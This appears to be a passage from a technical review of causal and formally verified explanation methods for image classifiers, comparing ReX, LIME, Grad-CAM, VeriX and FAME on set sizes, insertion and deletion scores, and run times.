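ReX finds smaller sets with little extra time. On an Nvidia A40 graphics processor, ReX and LIME each took about 4 seconds per image to score the pixels, RISE took about 10, and the gradient-based methods took about 3. Grad-CAM produced its map almost instantly. Extracting the set raised ReX's total to about 6 seconds and Grad-CAM's to about 4. Grad-CAM's extraction took longer than ReX's because its larger sets needed more steps.

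### Planted occlusions and hand-drawn outlines

An earlier experiment by the same group showed that size alone is a doubtful measure of quality. *Explanations for Occluded Images* (2021) introduced the "Photobombing" dataset, which consists of ImageNet photographs with patches added at recorded locations. The patches have nothing to do with the label, so a good explanation should avoid them. DeepCover, the 2020 version of the tool, found smaller sets than RISE, but its sets overlapped much more with the patches.

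For the journal version, Chockler and colleagues placed the patches so that the classifier's label stayed the same. With ResNet50, 97.4% of the average ReX set lay outside the patch, compared with 91.9% for KernelSHAP, 90.6% for LRP, 89.2% for LIME, 88.0% for RISE and 85.1% for Grad-CAM.

KernelSHAP's second place is odd because its sets cover two thirds of the image. If its ranking is close to random, its sets should include patch pixels roughly in proportion to the patch's area. The patch would then cover about 8% of the image, and a random selection would score about 92%. By that standard, most of the tools selected the patch more often than chance, and only ReX clearly avoided it. However, the patches may have affected the network even though they didn't change its label, in which case including some of their pixels would not be a mistake.

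The results for human outlines are more mixed. With ResNet50 on VOC2012, 64% of the average ReX set fell inside the outlined object, and no other tool exceeded 33%. On ECSSD, another collection with outlined objects, Grad-CAM reached 67% and LIME 65%, ahead of ReX's 62%. This contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that ReX leads on every measure except deletion. Chockler and colleagues note that smaller sets can contain fewer stray pixels even when a lower percentage of the set is inside the outline. The ECSSD averages imply that ReX's sets included roughly 1.6% of the image from outside the object, against 2.8% for Grad-CAM. As with the doctor's marks on the X-rays, a set with low overlap may also be correct if the network relies on something outside the outline.

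### What a high deletion curve means

Chockler and colleagues also scored the pixel rankings with the insertion and deletion tests, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed in *RISE* (2018) to evaluate maps without human outlines. Each score is the area under the confidence curve. A good map should have a large insertion area, because confidence rises quickly as pixels return, and a small deletion area, because confidence falls quickly as pixels disappear.

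Confidence on the whole image varies from photograph to photograph, so Chockler and colleagues divide each curve by that value. The insertion area can then exceed 1, since a part of the image may get a higher confidence than the whole. In the four-region example, A and B together reach 0.75, which is 1.25 times the confidence of the full picture. These are the average areas for ResNet50 on ImageNet:

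| Tool | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ReX | 1.110 | 0.340 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.006 | 0.407 |
| LIME | 0.987 | 0.331 |
| RISE | 0.890 | 0.373 |
| NoiseTunnel | 0.761 | 0.127 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.647 | 0.098 |
| LRP | 0.597 | 0.357 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.534 | 0.177 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.255 | 0.265 |

ReX has the best insertion area but does worse than five other tools on deletion. Chockler and colleagues argue that a high deletion area need not mean a poor map, because if an image contains several sufficient sets, masking the first leaves the others in place and the classifier's confidence stays high. In their examples, the map for a photograph of a bison has a single peak of responsibility, and the deletion area is 0.1. The map for a starfish has four peaks, each yielding a separate sufficient set, and the deletion area is 0.32 despite an insertion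 area of 0.97.

The four-region image supports the basic point. Masking A first lowers the confidence from 0.60 to 0.40, and masking any other region first lowers it less or raises it. Even with the best ranking, two thirds of the confidence remains after the first step, because B and C are also enough for the label.

But the existence of several sufficient sets cannot explain the differences between tools, because all the tools ran on the same photographs and the same network, so the available sets were the same. Yet GradientSHAP had a deletion area of 0.098, less than a third of ReX's. Chockler and colleagues argue that a map can achieve a low area only if, after the first sufficient set, pixels are masked in an almost random order that breaks up the remaining sets by accident.

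A random ranking should give the same insertion and deletion areas on average, because in both tests the classifier receives randomly chosen sets of pixels of every size. KernelSHAP's two areas are nearly equal, at 0.255 and 0.265, so its ranking behaves much like a random one. Yet its deletion area is lower than those of ReX, Grad-CAM, LIME and RISE, all of which have far better insertion areas. Masking pixels all over an image seems to disrupt the network sooner than masking one compact region after another, so a low deletion area does not prove that a map is good.

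GradientSHAP's area, however, is well below that of a random ranking, so its order must reflect which pixels the label depends on, and not only accidental damage. A ranking scores well on insertion if it puts a sufficient set first, and on deletion if it puts a contrastive set first. If an image has four separate sufficient sets, a ranking can list each set in full before starting the next, or it can begin with a few crucial pixels from each. The first order restores the label quickly but removes it slowly, and the second may do the reverse. ReX's deletion area may be high partly because its scores are based on sufficient sets and were never meant to find the pixels whose removal changes the label.

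Two photographs are also too few to show how often several sufficient sets cause a high curve. A stronger test would count the sufficient sets in every image of a dataset and check whether the deletion area rises with their number. It would have to be repeated with several fillings, because Picard and colleagues found that the choice of filling alone can change which tools score best on deletion.

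## Dividing one image into sufficient, complete and adjustment pixels

ReX ranks pixels by how much they help to keep a label, so masking the top-ranked pixels may not change the label. In the revised version of their paper, *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) use the same ranking to look for a complete set, which must be sufficient to keep the label and must also change it when masked. They then add adjustment pixels until the network is exactly as confident as it was on the whole image. This divides the image into a sufficient set, the other pixels of the complete set, the adjustment pixels, and the remaining pixels.

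### Adding confidence to the definitions

A sufficient set can keep the label with very low confidence, so Kelly and Chockler let the user require the set's confidence to be at least δ times the confidence on the whole image, where δ is between 0 and 1. Because this minimum scales with each image's confidence, it excludes no images, unlike Carter and colleagues' fixed threshold.

Let c(S) be the classifier's confidence in its label when only the pixels in S are visible, so that c(P) is its confidence on the whole image. A set S is **δ-complete** if it meets these three conditions and no smaller set inside S meets all of them:

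- label(S) = label(P)
- label(P∖S) ≠ label(P)
- c(S) ≥ δ · c(P)

The **inverse class** is label(P∖S), the label the classifier gives the image once the complete set is hidden. Adding the adjustment pixels to a δ-complete set gives a 1-complete set, with the original label and a confidence of exactly c(P). There may be no adjustment pixels, if the δ-complete set already has that confidence.

A set that is δ-complete with δ = 1 need not be 1-complete, because the first requires at least the original confidence and the second requires exactly that confidence. In the four-region image, the classifier's confidence is 0.60 on the whole image and 0.75 on {A, B}, so {A, B} is δ-complete for δ = 1 but not 1-complete. The other two complete sets, {A, C} at 0.50 and {B, C} at 0.35, are below 0.60, so they are neither. With δ = 0.5, the minimum is 0.30 and all three sets are δ-complete.

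Kelly and Chockler's formal definition also sets a confidence requirement for the image with the complete set masked. Their algorithm checks confidence only when the complete set is shown alone, so the classifier may have low confidence in the inverse class, which is the class it assigns to the masked image.

### Searching for a complete set

Finding an exactly minimal set is intractable here too, so Kelly and Chockler approximate it with a greedy search:

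1. Rank the pixels by responsibility, highest first, and multiply the original confidence by δ to get the minimum.
2. Start with two images, one that consists only of the filling and one that is an untouched copy of the photograph.
3. Take the next pixel in the ranking. Reveal it in the blank image and mask it in the photograph.
4. Run the classifier on both images. Stop if the revealed pixels get the original label, the masked photograph gets a different one, and the confidence on the revealed pixels reaches the minimum. Otherwise go back to step 3.

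This amounts to running the insertion and deletion tests side by side and stopping as soon as both give the desired result. If the fully masked image has a different label from the original, the search always finds an answer, because the whole image passes all three tests.

Suppose the four regions are ranked A, B, C, D and δ is 1. The search first reveals A, which the classifier labels "ladybird" with a confidence of 0.25. When A is masked in the photograph, the label is still "ladybird", with a confidence of 0.40, so A fails the second and third tests. The search then reveals B as well. The classifier labels A and B together "ladybird" with a confidence of 0.75, and masking both changes the label. This pair passes all three tests, so the search returns {A, B}.

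The printed algorithm returns only the point at which all three tests pass, so it would not give a separate sufficient set. The ReX tool evidently records more, since the *_utils* page of its code reference lists one stored position for the sufficient set and another for the contrastive set. A single pass down the ranking can therefore record where the label first returns and continue until the other tests also pass. In the example, the sufficient set would be {A} and the complete set {A, B}.

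As with ReX's sufficient sets, the result always passes the tests but may not be minimal. The search can only return the top part of the ranking, so it must include every pixel that ranks above the last one it needs. The label also tends to survive much of the deletion test when pixels are removed in ReX's order, as ReX's high deletion scores showed. The search may therefore have to add many pixels before masking them changes the label, which would make the complete set larger than necessary.

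ReX's manual describes another way to find a complete set, without a confidence requirement. The tool looks for several separate sufficient sets and tests combinations of them until one also changes the label when masked. For the tandem, this combined different parts of the bicycle. Testing many combinations can take a lot of computation, and the search can fail with an error message if the image contains more sufficient sets than the tool has found. On the four-region image, the sufficient set {B, C} passes both label tests by itself, so this method could return it at 0.35, while the ranked search returns {A, B}, which is also complete, at 0.75.

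### Searching for the adjustment pixels

The search for adjustment pixels starts from the complete set and adds the remaining pixels in the opposite order, lowest responsibility first. After each addition, it masks everything outside the enlarged set and runs the classifier again. It stops when the classifier's confidence equals its confidence on the whole image. Exact equality is hard to reach, so Kelly and Chockler required a match to four decimal places in their experiments.

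In the example, the search starts with {A, B}, which has a confidence of 0.75, and adds D, the lowest-ranked region. The confidence falls to 0.60, the value for the whole image, so D is the adjustment set and {A, B, D} is 1-complete. If the search had added the higher-ranked region, C, first, the confidence would have fallen to 0.70, then to 0.60 once D was added. The adjustment set would have been {C, D} and the 1-complete set the entire image. The algorithm adds the lowest-ranked pixels first, but the definition of a 1-complete set does not require this order.

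The ranking matters as well. The table gives the results of the two searches for three different rankings of the same four regions.

| Ranking | δ | Complete set found | Adjustment regions | 1-complete set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1 | {A, B}, 0.75 | D | {A, B, D} |
| A, C, B, D | 1 | {A, B, C}, 0.70 | D | whole image |
| A, C, B, D | 0.5 | {A, C}, 0.50 | B and D | whole image |
| A, D, B, C | 1 | {A, B, D}, 0.60 | none needed | {A, B, D} |

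B and C have the same responsibility under the set-size rule, so A, B, C, D and A, C, B, D are equally correct rankings. How the tool breaks the tie determines whether the complete set for δ = 1 has two regions or three. {A, B, C} is not minimal, since {A, B} passes every test. In the last row, D moves up to second place, which could happen because ReX only approximates responsibility. The complete set then includes D and no adjustment pixels are left, although the classifier has not changed.

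The stopping rule in the printed algorithm compares only the confidence, so the search could stop at a set that the classifier labels differently but with the same score. ReX's version of the function also takes the original label as an input, which should prevent this. Its code reference lists a default precision of two decimals for this function, while the experiments used four. A search with the default setting would usually stop earlier and return fewer adjustment pixels for the same image.

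### A washbasin, a ladybird, a monkey and an ox

Kelly and Chockler illustrate the full decomposition with a photograph that ResNet50 labels "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. The sufficient set is very small and has a confidence of only 0.04. The δ-complete set is larger and reaches 0.757, more than the whole photograph does. Masking this set changed the network's answer to "toilet seat". Lowering the confidence to 0.6 again required so many adjustment pixels that the 1-complete set covers 82% of the image.

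The network also labels the adjustment pixels "washbasin" when given them alone, even though adding them to the complete set lowers its confidence in that label. Masking the complete set leaves the adjustment pixels and the 18% of the image that belongs to neither set, and the network labels these together "toilet seat". Since the search adds the lowest-ranked pixels first, the 18% must rank just below the complete set. ReX therefore rated these pixels as more important for "washbasin" than the adjustment pixels, yet adding them to the adjustment pixels changes the label to "toilet seat".

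The inverse class is hard to interpret. Kelly and Chockler treat it as a description of what remains in the image. "Toilet seat" could mean that the rest of the photograph contains evidence of a toilet, or that the network associates bathrooms with toilets. The filling may also contribute, because a smooth blank shape where the basin used to be might look like a seat. Masking the same pixels with several different fillings would help to distinguish these explanations.

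The paper's evidence that image classifiers are not monotonic is a photograph of a ladybird. A small set of its pixels is enough for the label "ladybug", but adding a few more pixels from the photograph changes the label to "eft", a young newt. The paper gives the number of added pixels as 10 in one place and 20 in another, but even 20 pixels are only 0.04% of a 224 by 224 image. Masking the complete set changes the label to another beetle, "leaf beetle".

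ReX's manual works through a similar photograph with slightly different numbers. ResNet50 has a confidence of 0.4522 on the whole image and 0.488 on the complete set, so the adjustment pixels have to lower it by about 0.04. ResNet50 labels the adjustment pixels alone "bell pepper", with a confidence of 0.08. The manual says there may be many ways to choose an adjustment set, and gives a second result for the same photograph with 50 starting cuts instead of the usual 20.

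For a photograph of a colobus monkey, the inverse class is very close to the original label. Without the complete set, ResNet50 labels the image as a guenon, which is another monkey. The complete set covers the muzzle, and Kelly and Chockler conclude that the network relies on the muzzle to narrow its answer down to "colobus". A sufficient set could not provide such a specific finding, because it might include pixels that indicate a monkey of any kind. Here the rest of the photograph is evidently enough for "monkey", and hiding the muzzle changes only the species. One example with one filling for the hidden pixels doesn't show that the network uses the muzzle this way in other photographs of colobus monkeys.

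The opposite extreme is a photograph that MobileNet, a compact convolutional network, wrongly labels "ox". The inverse class is "moped", and MobileNet labels the adjustment pixels alone "picket fence". This photograph's inverse class was the least related to the original label of all the VOC2012 photographs that Kelly and Chockler ran through MobileNet. They suggest that the original mistake may explain the odd result. MobileNet's confidence in the original label was also low, at 0.2919, and its confidence in the inverse class was less than half that, at 0.133. This set would fail if the minimum confidence for δ = 1 also applied to the masked image, as the formal definition suggests.

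| Photograph | Whole image | Complete set alone | Inverse class | Adjustment pixels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washbasin | 0.6 | 0.757 | toilet seat | washbasin |
| Ladybird in the manual | 0.4522 | 0.488 | – | bell pepper |
| "Ox" | 0.2919 | 0.298 | moped | picket fence |

### Results on three networks and three datasets

Kelly and Chockler ran both searches with ResNet50, MobileNet and Swin_t, a small vision transformer that compares patches within local windows. They used about 4,000 validation photographs from ImageNet, together with VOC2012 and ECSSD, and kept ReX's default filling and number of starting cuts. On an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, finding all the sets took about 6 seconds per image for ResNet50 and MobileNet and about 16 for Swin_t. ReX had taken roughly 6 seconds to find a sufficient set alone, on a slower processor, so finding the additional sets seems to add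 little time.

With δ = 1, ResNet50 generally needed the fewest pixels for both sufficient and complete sets. MobileNet needed more pixels than the others to keep the label but had the smallest adjustment sets. Kelly and Chockler infer that MobileNet's complete sets already contain nearly everything that determines its confidence. Part of the difference may arise simply because a larger complete set leaves fewer pixels for the adjustment set. Comparing the size of each adjustment set with the number of pixels outside the complete set would separate the two explanations.

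Lowering δ to 0.5 had a similar effect within each network, making the complete sets smaller and the adjustment sets generally larger on all three datasets. Kelly and Chockler describe this as a trade-off and advise users to choose δ according to what they want to learn about the network. The same happens in the four-region image with the ranking A, C, B, D, where lowering δ from 1 to 0.5 moves B from the complete set to the adjustment set. The 1-complete set remains the whole image.

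Kelly and Chockler measured how closely the labels are related using the ImageNet hierarchy, a tree in which general categories branch into more specific ones. The distance between two classes is the number of links on the shortest path between them. Two classes with the same parent are two links apart, and the largest distance is 24. The inverse class was usually fairly close to the original label, and the distances followed a very similar pattern for all three networks and all three datasets. The same was true when δ was set to 0.5, and in a small additional study of three classes from Caltech-256, a collection of simpler images.

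The short distances may mean that hiding the complete set usually removes the details that distinguish a class from related ones, as with the colobus monkey. But a network's second choice for an unaltered photograph is often a related class too. If the inverse class is mostly that second choice, the short distances reflect which classes the network tends to confuse, and the complete set adds little. Measuring the distance to the second-ranked class for the same photographs would settle the question. The tree also groups things by kind, not by where they occur, so it can't capture the link between a washbasin and a toilet seat, which are both found in bathrooms.

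The distances between the adjustment pixels' own label and the original label had a clearly different pattern on ImageNet than on VOC2012 and ECSSD. These distances are not directly comparable with those for the inverse class, which by definition differs from the original label, because an adjustment set can get the original label, as with the washbasin, and then the distance is zero.

### The same searches with LIME and Grad-CAM

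Neither search depends on how the pixels were ranked, so Kelly and Chockler also ran both on rankings from LIME and Grad-CAM. The average sufficient set covered about 4% of the image with ReX and about 14% with LIME. The average 1-complete set was nearly the same size with all three tools, at between 53% and 59% of the image.

The smaller sufficient sets agree with the earlier comparison by Chockler and colleagues, but the same caution applies because ReX's scores favour small sufficient sets. The similar size of the 1-complete sets is more surprising, and might mean that a network's confidence depends on more than half of a typical photograph, whichever pixels a tool ranks as most important. That would be useful to know, because a user who sees only a sufficient set covering 4% of the image might assume that the rest hardly matters.

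However, the stopping rule alone could produce sets of about this size. If a complete set covers 10% of an image and the search then stops at a random point on the way to the whole image, the average 1-complete set would cover 55%. Nearly random stopping is plausible because the confidence has to match the original value to four decimals. A single step can take it from slightly above that value to slightly below without a match, and the search then continues. A match becomes more likely near the end, when only a few pixels are missing, which would make the sets larger still.

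Repeating the search with a looser rule, one that accepts any confidence within 0.01 of the original, would show how much the matching rule contributes to the average. If the average fell sharply, most of the 53% to 59% would be due to requiring a closer match. If it hardly changed, the figures would be better evidence that the network's confidence depends on much of the image.

### What adjustment pixels reveal about a classifier

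Kelly and Chockler aim to divide an image into sets with different functions. They don't claim that these sets are easier for people to understand than other explanations, but they argue that the sets reveal important information about how the network works. This argument is fairly direct for the complete set, because anyone can show those pixels alone, mask them in the photograph, and confirm both results, but it is weaker for the adjustment pixels.

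In all three images in the table above, the adjustment pixels lower the network's confidence. With δ = 1, the complete set must give at least as much confidence as the whole image, so adding the adjustment pixels can only lower the confidence or leave it unchanged. The drop therefore doesn't by itself show that these pixels contain evidence against the label. With δ = 0.5, the complete set may give lower confidence than the whole image, in which case the adjustment pixels raise it. Whether they count for or against the label can depend on δ as well as on the image.

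The label that the adjustment pixels get when shown alone is not good evidence of their role either. ResNet50 classifies the ladybird's adjustment pixels as "bell pepper" with a confidence of 0.08 when everything else in the image is filling, but the same pixels may not suggest a bell pepper when the ladybird is visible. A more direct test would add them to the complete set and record which classes gain the confidence that "ladybird" loses. The label would describe what the pixels contribute if "bell pepper" gained most of that confidence, but not if the gain were spread over hundreds of classes.

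The adjustment search begins with the pixels ReX ranked lowest, so the adjustment set usually starts with these, often the background. A "picket fence" among the adjustment pixels of an "ox" may therefore reflect where the search started more than which pixels most influence the confidence. Pixels ranked just below the complete set could have a much larger effect, as the washbasin's missing 18% suggests, but be left out of the adjustment set because the search reaches its target before it gets to them.

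The ranking depends on some settings unrelated to the classifier. The random starting cuts differ from run to run unless the user fixes them, as Kelly and Chockler did. ReX's manual describes an option that multiplies each region's responsibility by how far the search has subdivided it. This gives sharper peaks but lowers the scores of less prominent sufficient sets. The manual advises against it for contrastive explanations, probably because a complete set often has to include part of every alternative sufficient set before the label changes. If the alternatives rank low, the search adds many irrelevant pixels to the complete set before reaching them.

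The filling affects adjustment pixels differently from the other sets. Confidence on the whole image involves no filling, while confidence on the complete set is measured with most of the image masked. The difference between the two therefore reflects both the missing content and the filling. If a filling raises the score for "washbasin", the adjustment pixels have to compensate for it, and some will belong to the set only because they replace the filling. Kelly and Chockler's definitions allow any filling, including another image, and ReX's *Command line usage* page lists alternatives to the default, such as another fixed value or the lowest value in the input. The main experiments used only 0, so they can't show how much the adjustment sets would change with a different filling.

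Kelly and Chockler also report no test on a network whose behaviour is already known. White and colleagues' artificial ellipses, which were labelled by a fixed rule, suggest how such a test might work. Researchers could train a network on images in which a small mark makes one class less likely, confirm that adding the mark lowers the network's confidence, and check whether the adjustment pixels include it. For comparison, they could add random pixels to the same complete set until the confidence matched the original. If this took no longer and the random pixels included the mark just as often, researchers would learn nothing particular about the network from the adjustment set.

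## Sets proved sufficient whatever the other pixels contain

Each set in Kelly and Chockler's decomposition passed its tests with one filling for the hidden pixels, but their ladybird photograph showed that a sufficient set can lose the label when a few of those pixels are restored. Researchers who explain classifiers with formal logic set a stricter condition. A program called a network verifier has to prove that the set keeps the label whatever values the other pixels take within a stated range.

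### Abductive and contrastive explanations

For an image x, let the range R be the set of altered images to consider. R might contain every image of the same size, every partial masking of x, or every image in which no pixel differs from x by more than a small amount ε.

- S is an **abductive explanation** if every image in R that matches x on S gets the same label as x, and no smaller set inside S has this property.
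- T is a **contrastive explanation** if at least one image in R that matches x everywhere outside T gets a different label, and no smaller set inside T has this property.

An abductive explanation is a robustly sufficient set over the range R. If R consists of the partial maskings that use a single filling, the contrastive explanations are the contrastive sets defined earlier.

Ignatiev and colleagues take R to be all possible inputs and prove that the two kinds of explanation are dual. Every contrastive explanation is a minimal set that shares at least one pixel with every abductive explanation, and the same holds with the two terms exchanged. If S is an abductive explanation, changing only pixels outside S can't change the label, so any set of pixels that can change the label must include at least one from S. Conversely, suppose a set H shares a pixel with every abductive explanation. The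 pixels outside H then contain no abductive explanation, so fixing them doesn't guarantee the label, and changing only pixels in H can change it.

If R is the set of sixteen partial maskings of the four-region image, region A alone is not abductive, because revealing D as well gives "newt". When A and B are visible, C and D can each be visible or masked, and the classifier labels all four resulting images "ladybird". The same is true for A with C and for B with C. The abductive explanations are therefore {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}. These are also the three contrastive sets, and each shares a region with all three abductive explanations. No single region belongs to all three, since A is not in {B, C}, B is not in {A, C} and C is not in {A, B}.

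Duality fails for the ordinary sufficient sets, {A} and {B, C}. The minimal sets that intersect both are {A, B} and {A, C}. Deriving the contrastive sets this way would miss {B, C}, even though masking {B, C} changes the label from "ladybird" to "newt".

The two kinds of explanation usually differ more than they do here. Ignatiev and colleagues use a decision tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip a text. It predicts "skips" for long texts and for short follow-ups by unknown authors, and "reads" for all other short texts. For a short text that starts a new thread and has a known author, one contrastive explanation is the length alone. Another is the thread and the author together, because changing both gives "skips" but changing only one does not. By duality, the abductive explanations are length with thread and length with author. Ignatiev and colleagues name only the first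 and call it the only one, which appears to be a mistake. If it were the only one, changing the thread alone would change the prediction, but their tree still predicts "reads" after that change.

### How a verifier proves that a set is enough

For images, R is usually the set of all changes within ε. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.05 lets each free pixel become lighter or darker by up to 5% of the full scale. There are infinitely many such images, so a verifier calculates limits on the network's scores instead of testing them one by one.

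*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) works through an example network with three inputs. For the input (0, 1, 1), the network gives class 1 a score of 15 and class 2 a score of 46. Suppose the last two inputs stay at 1 and the first can take any value between 0 and 1. One hidden neuron computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, so its value lies between 3 and 5. Carrying such intervals forward layer by layer gives a score between 15 and 22 for class 1 and between 46 and 55 for class 2. These intervals do not overlap, so the network predicts class 2 whatever the first input is, and the last two inputs are sufficient. They are not a minimal set, because the third input alone is also sufficient.

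If the intervals overlap, the calculation proves nothing. It combines extreme values that may never occur together, so the intervals are often wider than the range of scores the network can produce. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive value and replace a negative one with 0. An exact verifier then considers these two cases separately for one neuron, recalculates the limits, and continues with other neurons until it has proved every case or found an altered image with a different label. In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with every neuron, so practical verifiers stop at a time limit and may give no answer.

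### Dropping pixels one at a time

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, use a verifier to find a set that is both sufficient and minimal:

1. Start with every pixel fixed at its original value.
2. Let the next pixel vary by up to ε, together with all the pixels already freed.
3. Ask the verifier whether the label can change. If it can't, free the pixel permanently. If it can, keep the pixel in the explanation and save the verifier's counterexample.
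4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every pixel has had its turn.

The same procedure works on the four-region image if "vary" means "be visible or masked". In the order D, C, B, A, it frees D and then C, because A and B guarantee the label. It can't free B, since A and D visible together give "newt", and it can't free A, since B alone gives another label. The result is {A, B}. If the procedure starts with A instead, it frees A and then D, and returns {B, C}.

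One pass is enough to make the set minimal. Fixing another pixel can't break a guarantee that covers every value of that pixel, so a pixel that can't be freed at one step can't be freed later, when more pixels vary. Carter and colleagues' backward selection tests only one filling, so one pass may not make its set minimal.

A minimal set may not be the smallest. *Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) uses duality to limit how much larger it might be. If altering a single pixel can change the label, every abductive explanation contains that pixel. If altering two pixels together can change the label, but altering either one alone cannot, every abductive explanation contains at least one of the two. No abductive explanation can therefore be smaller than the number of such single pixels plus the fewest pixels needed to include one from every such pair. If this lower limit is five and the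 search has found a set of seven, that set is at most 7/5 times the smallest size. In the four-region image, no single region changes the label, and it takes two regions to include one from each of the three pairs, so the lower limit is two. All three abductive explanations contain two regions and are therefore as small as possible.

The order in which pixels are tried also affects the size of the explanation. Wu and colleagues first try the pixels that the network is least sensitive to, since these are the most likely to be freed. For a handwritten "2", their explanation contained pixels from both the digit and the background. They suggest that some dark pixels must stay dark for the network to rule out "0" or "3". A search that only reveals pixels against a dark filling could leave out these background pixels, because the filling already makes them dark.

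### Sizes, times and networks

Searching one pixel at a time takes 784 queries for a 28 by 28 pixel handwritten digit from MNIST and 1,024 for a 32 by 32 photograph. Each query also gets harder as more pixels vary. Bassan and colleagues speed up the queries by merging neurons that behave alike, which produces a smaller network whose output is an interval containing the original network's output. Anything proved for the small network therefore holds for the original one. If the proof fails, the method looks for a counterexample and tries it on the original network. If that doesn't settle the question, it restores some merged neurons and tries again.

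They compared this with the ordinary search on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs of GTSRB. The digit network had fully connected layers of 200 neurons, and the other two were small convolutional networks. ε was 0.01 for digits and signs and 0.001 for CIFAR-10, whose network was not very robust. The table gives the number of pixels still fixed when the search reached its time limit, and the average time to complete a search without the limit.

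| Images | Time limit | Pixels left, ordinary search | Pixels left, merged neurons | Time to finish, ordinary | Time to finish, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 s | 409 of 784 | 204 of 784 | 208 s | 122 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 s | 449 of 1,024 | 308 of 1,024 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s |
| GTSRB | 10,000 s | 502 of 1,024 | 231 of 1,024 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s |

Without a time limit, both searches end with the same set, so merging neurons saves time but does not improve the final explanation. A search that runs out of time still returns a set proved sufficient, because it frees a pixel only after proving that the remaining pixels are enough. The faster method took almost three hours per traffic sign on average.

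Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, free many pixels at once. Testing pixels separately can't justify this. In the four-region image, masking any one region keeps the label, yet masking A and B together removes it. FAME instead calculates one upper limit for the whole batch. For each rival class i, let bᵢ be the limit on its lead over the original label before any pixel changes, and let cᵢⱼ be the most that pixel j can add to that lead. It is safe to free a batch F if

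bᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼ ≤ 0 for every rival i, where the sum runs over the pixels j in F.

The original label starts ahead, so bᵢ is normally negative and acts as a budget. In an example from the paper, the budgets are 10 against one rival and 20 against another, and freeing each of three pixels would use (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3) of them. The method first frees the third pixel, because its largest share of either budget, 30%, is the smallest of the three. Freeing the first pixel as well brings the totals to 5 and 11. The second pixel stays fixed, because freeing it too would bring the first total to 12, above the budget of 10. FAME then recalculates the limits and looks for another batch of pixels to free. To keep the limits tight, it also caps how many additional pixels may vary at once.

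Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+, a faster version of VeriX introduced in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024). They used ε = 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for signs. Each cell gives the explanation size and the time per image, averaged over the images whose label could change within ε. In the last column, VeriX+ reduces the set found by FAME to a truly minimal one.

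| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280.2, 13.9 s | 225.1, 8.8 s | 224.4, 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 159.8, 56.7 s | 122.1, 5.6 s | 113.5, 33.8 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313.4, 56.2 s | 332.7, 5.3 s | 332.7, 9.3 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338.3, 185.0 s | 322.4, 7.4 s | 322.4, 138.1 s |

FAME was faster on all four networks. Its explanations were smaller on three of them but larger on the fully connected sign network, so the paper's statement that they are consistently smaller is too strong. The networks are also very small. Each fully connected one has two hidden layers of ten neurons, and the sign networks distinguish only the ten most common of 43 classes.

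A harder test used ResNet-2B, a network for CIFAR-10 with five convolutional layers, and an ε of 2/255. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. A single round of FAME freed only about 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, because the limits were too loose. Repeated rounds freed 476 pixels on average and took about 32 minutes per image on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. Boumazouza and colleagues report an average of 241 freed pixels for the full procedure, which also tests the remaining pixels individually. Those individual tests can only free more pixels, so the two averages can't come from the same runs. The explanation covers about 53% of the image if 476 pixels are freed and about 76% if 241 are.

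De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, worked with larger networks, including one for MNIST with about 230,000 ReLU neurons. At this size many queries end without an answer. An ordinary search has to keep every pixel whose query is unanswered, and for one digit the explanation covered so much of the image that it was hardly informative. Their method, FaVeX, separates these pixels from those with a counterexample and lets them vary in later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find. For the same digit, the pixels with counterexamples covered only a small part of the image and pointed to a recognisable change into another digit.

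Those pixels may not be needed, though. In De Palma and colleagues' example with nine inputs, an ordinary search keeps inputs 6, 7 and 9 and proves that input 8 can vary. FaVeX marks input 7 as unknown and lets it vary, then finds a counterexample for input 8. Its explanation contains inputs 6 to 9 and ranks input 8 above input 7, although input 8 could be left out if input 7 stays fixed.

### Whether the methods need monotonic or linear models

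VeriX, FAME and the neuron-merging method have all produced proved sets for networks that classify images, and none of them assumes that the network is monotonic or linear. Kelly and Chockler are therefore wrong, if taken literally, when they write that abductive and contrastive explanations can be computed effectively only for monotonic or linear models and are thus unsuitable for image classifiers. They are closer to the evidence in their discussion of related work, where they write that logic-based methods "usually" need such assumptions.

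Their claim is better supported as one about speed. With a monotonic classifier, a set that keeps the label with everything else masked also keeps it under every partial masking, so running the classifier once would replace a proof. For a general network, each pixel requires a verifier query, and the time for a single query can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) covers an intermediate case, additive models, which process each input in a separate small network and add up the results. After a preparatory step that ranks the inputs, the number of queries needed to find the smallest sufficient set grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, whereas in a general network finding that set can take exponentially many queries.

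"Monotonic" also has two meanings here. Kelly and Chockler take their definition from the logic literature, where the classes are ordered and raising the value of any feature never lowers the class. This could suit a model that assigns credit grades, but "ladybug" and "eft" have no natural order. They use their ladybug photograph to test a different property, which is whether revealing pixels can remove a label. The two definitions agree if each feature records only whether a pixel is visible and the only classes are "original label" and "any other label", with the original label ranked higher.

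The methods are still far from handling the classifiers that Kelly and Chockler explain. The images in the experiments had at most 1,024 pixels, compared with 50,176 for ResNet50. The two most complex networks had also been trained to resist small changes, which generally makes proofs easier. De Palma and colleagues' large digit network came from research on training networks for verification, and the developers of ResNet-2B trained it against adversarial changes. A verifier also needs the network's weights, so unlike ReX, it can't explain a commercial system that returns only labels and scores.

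### The equivalence and hardness results

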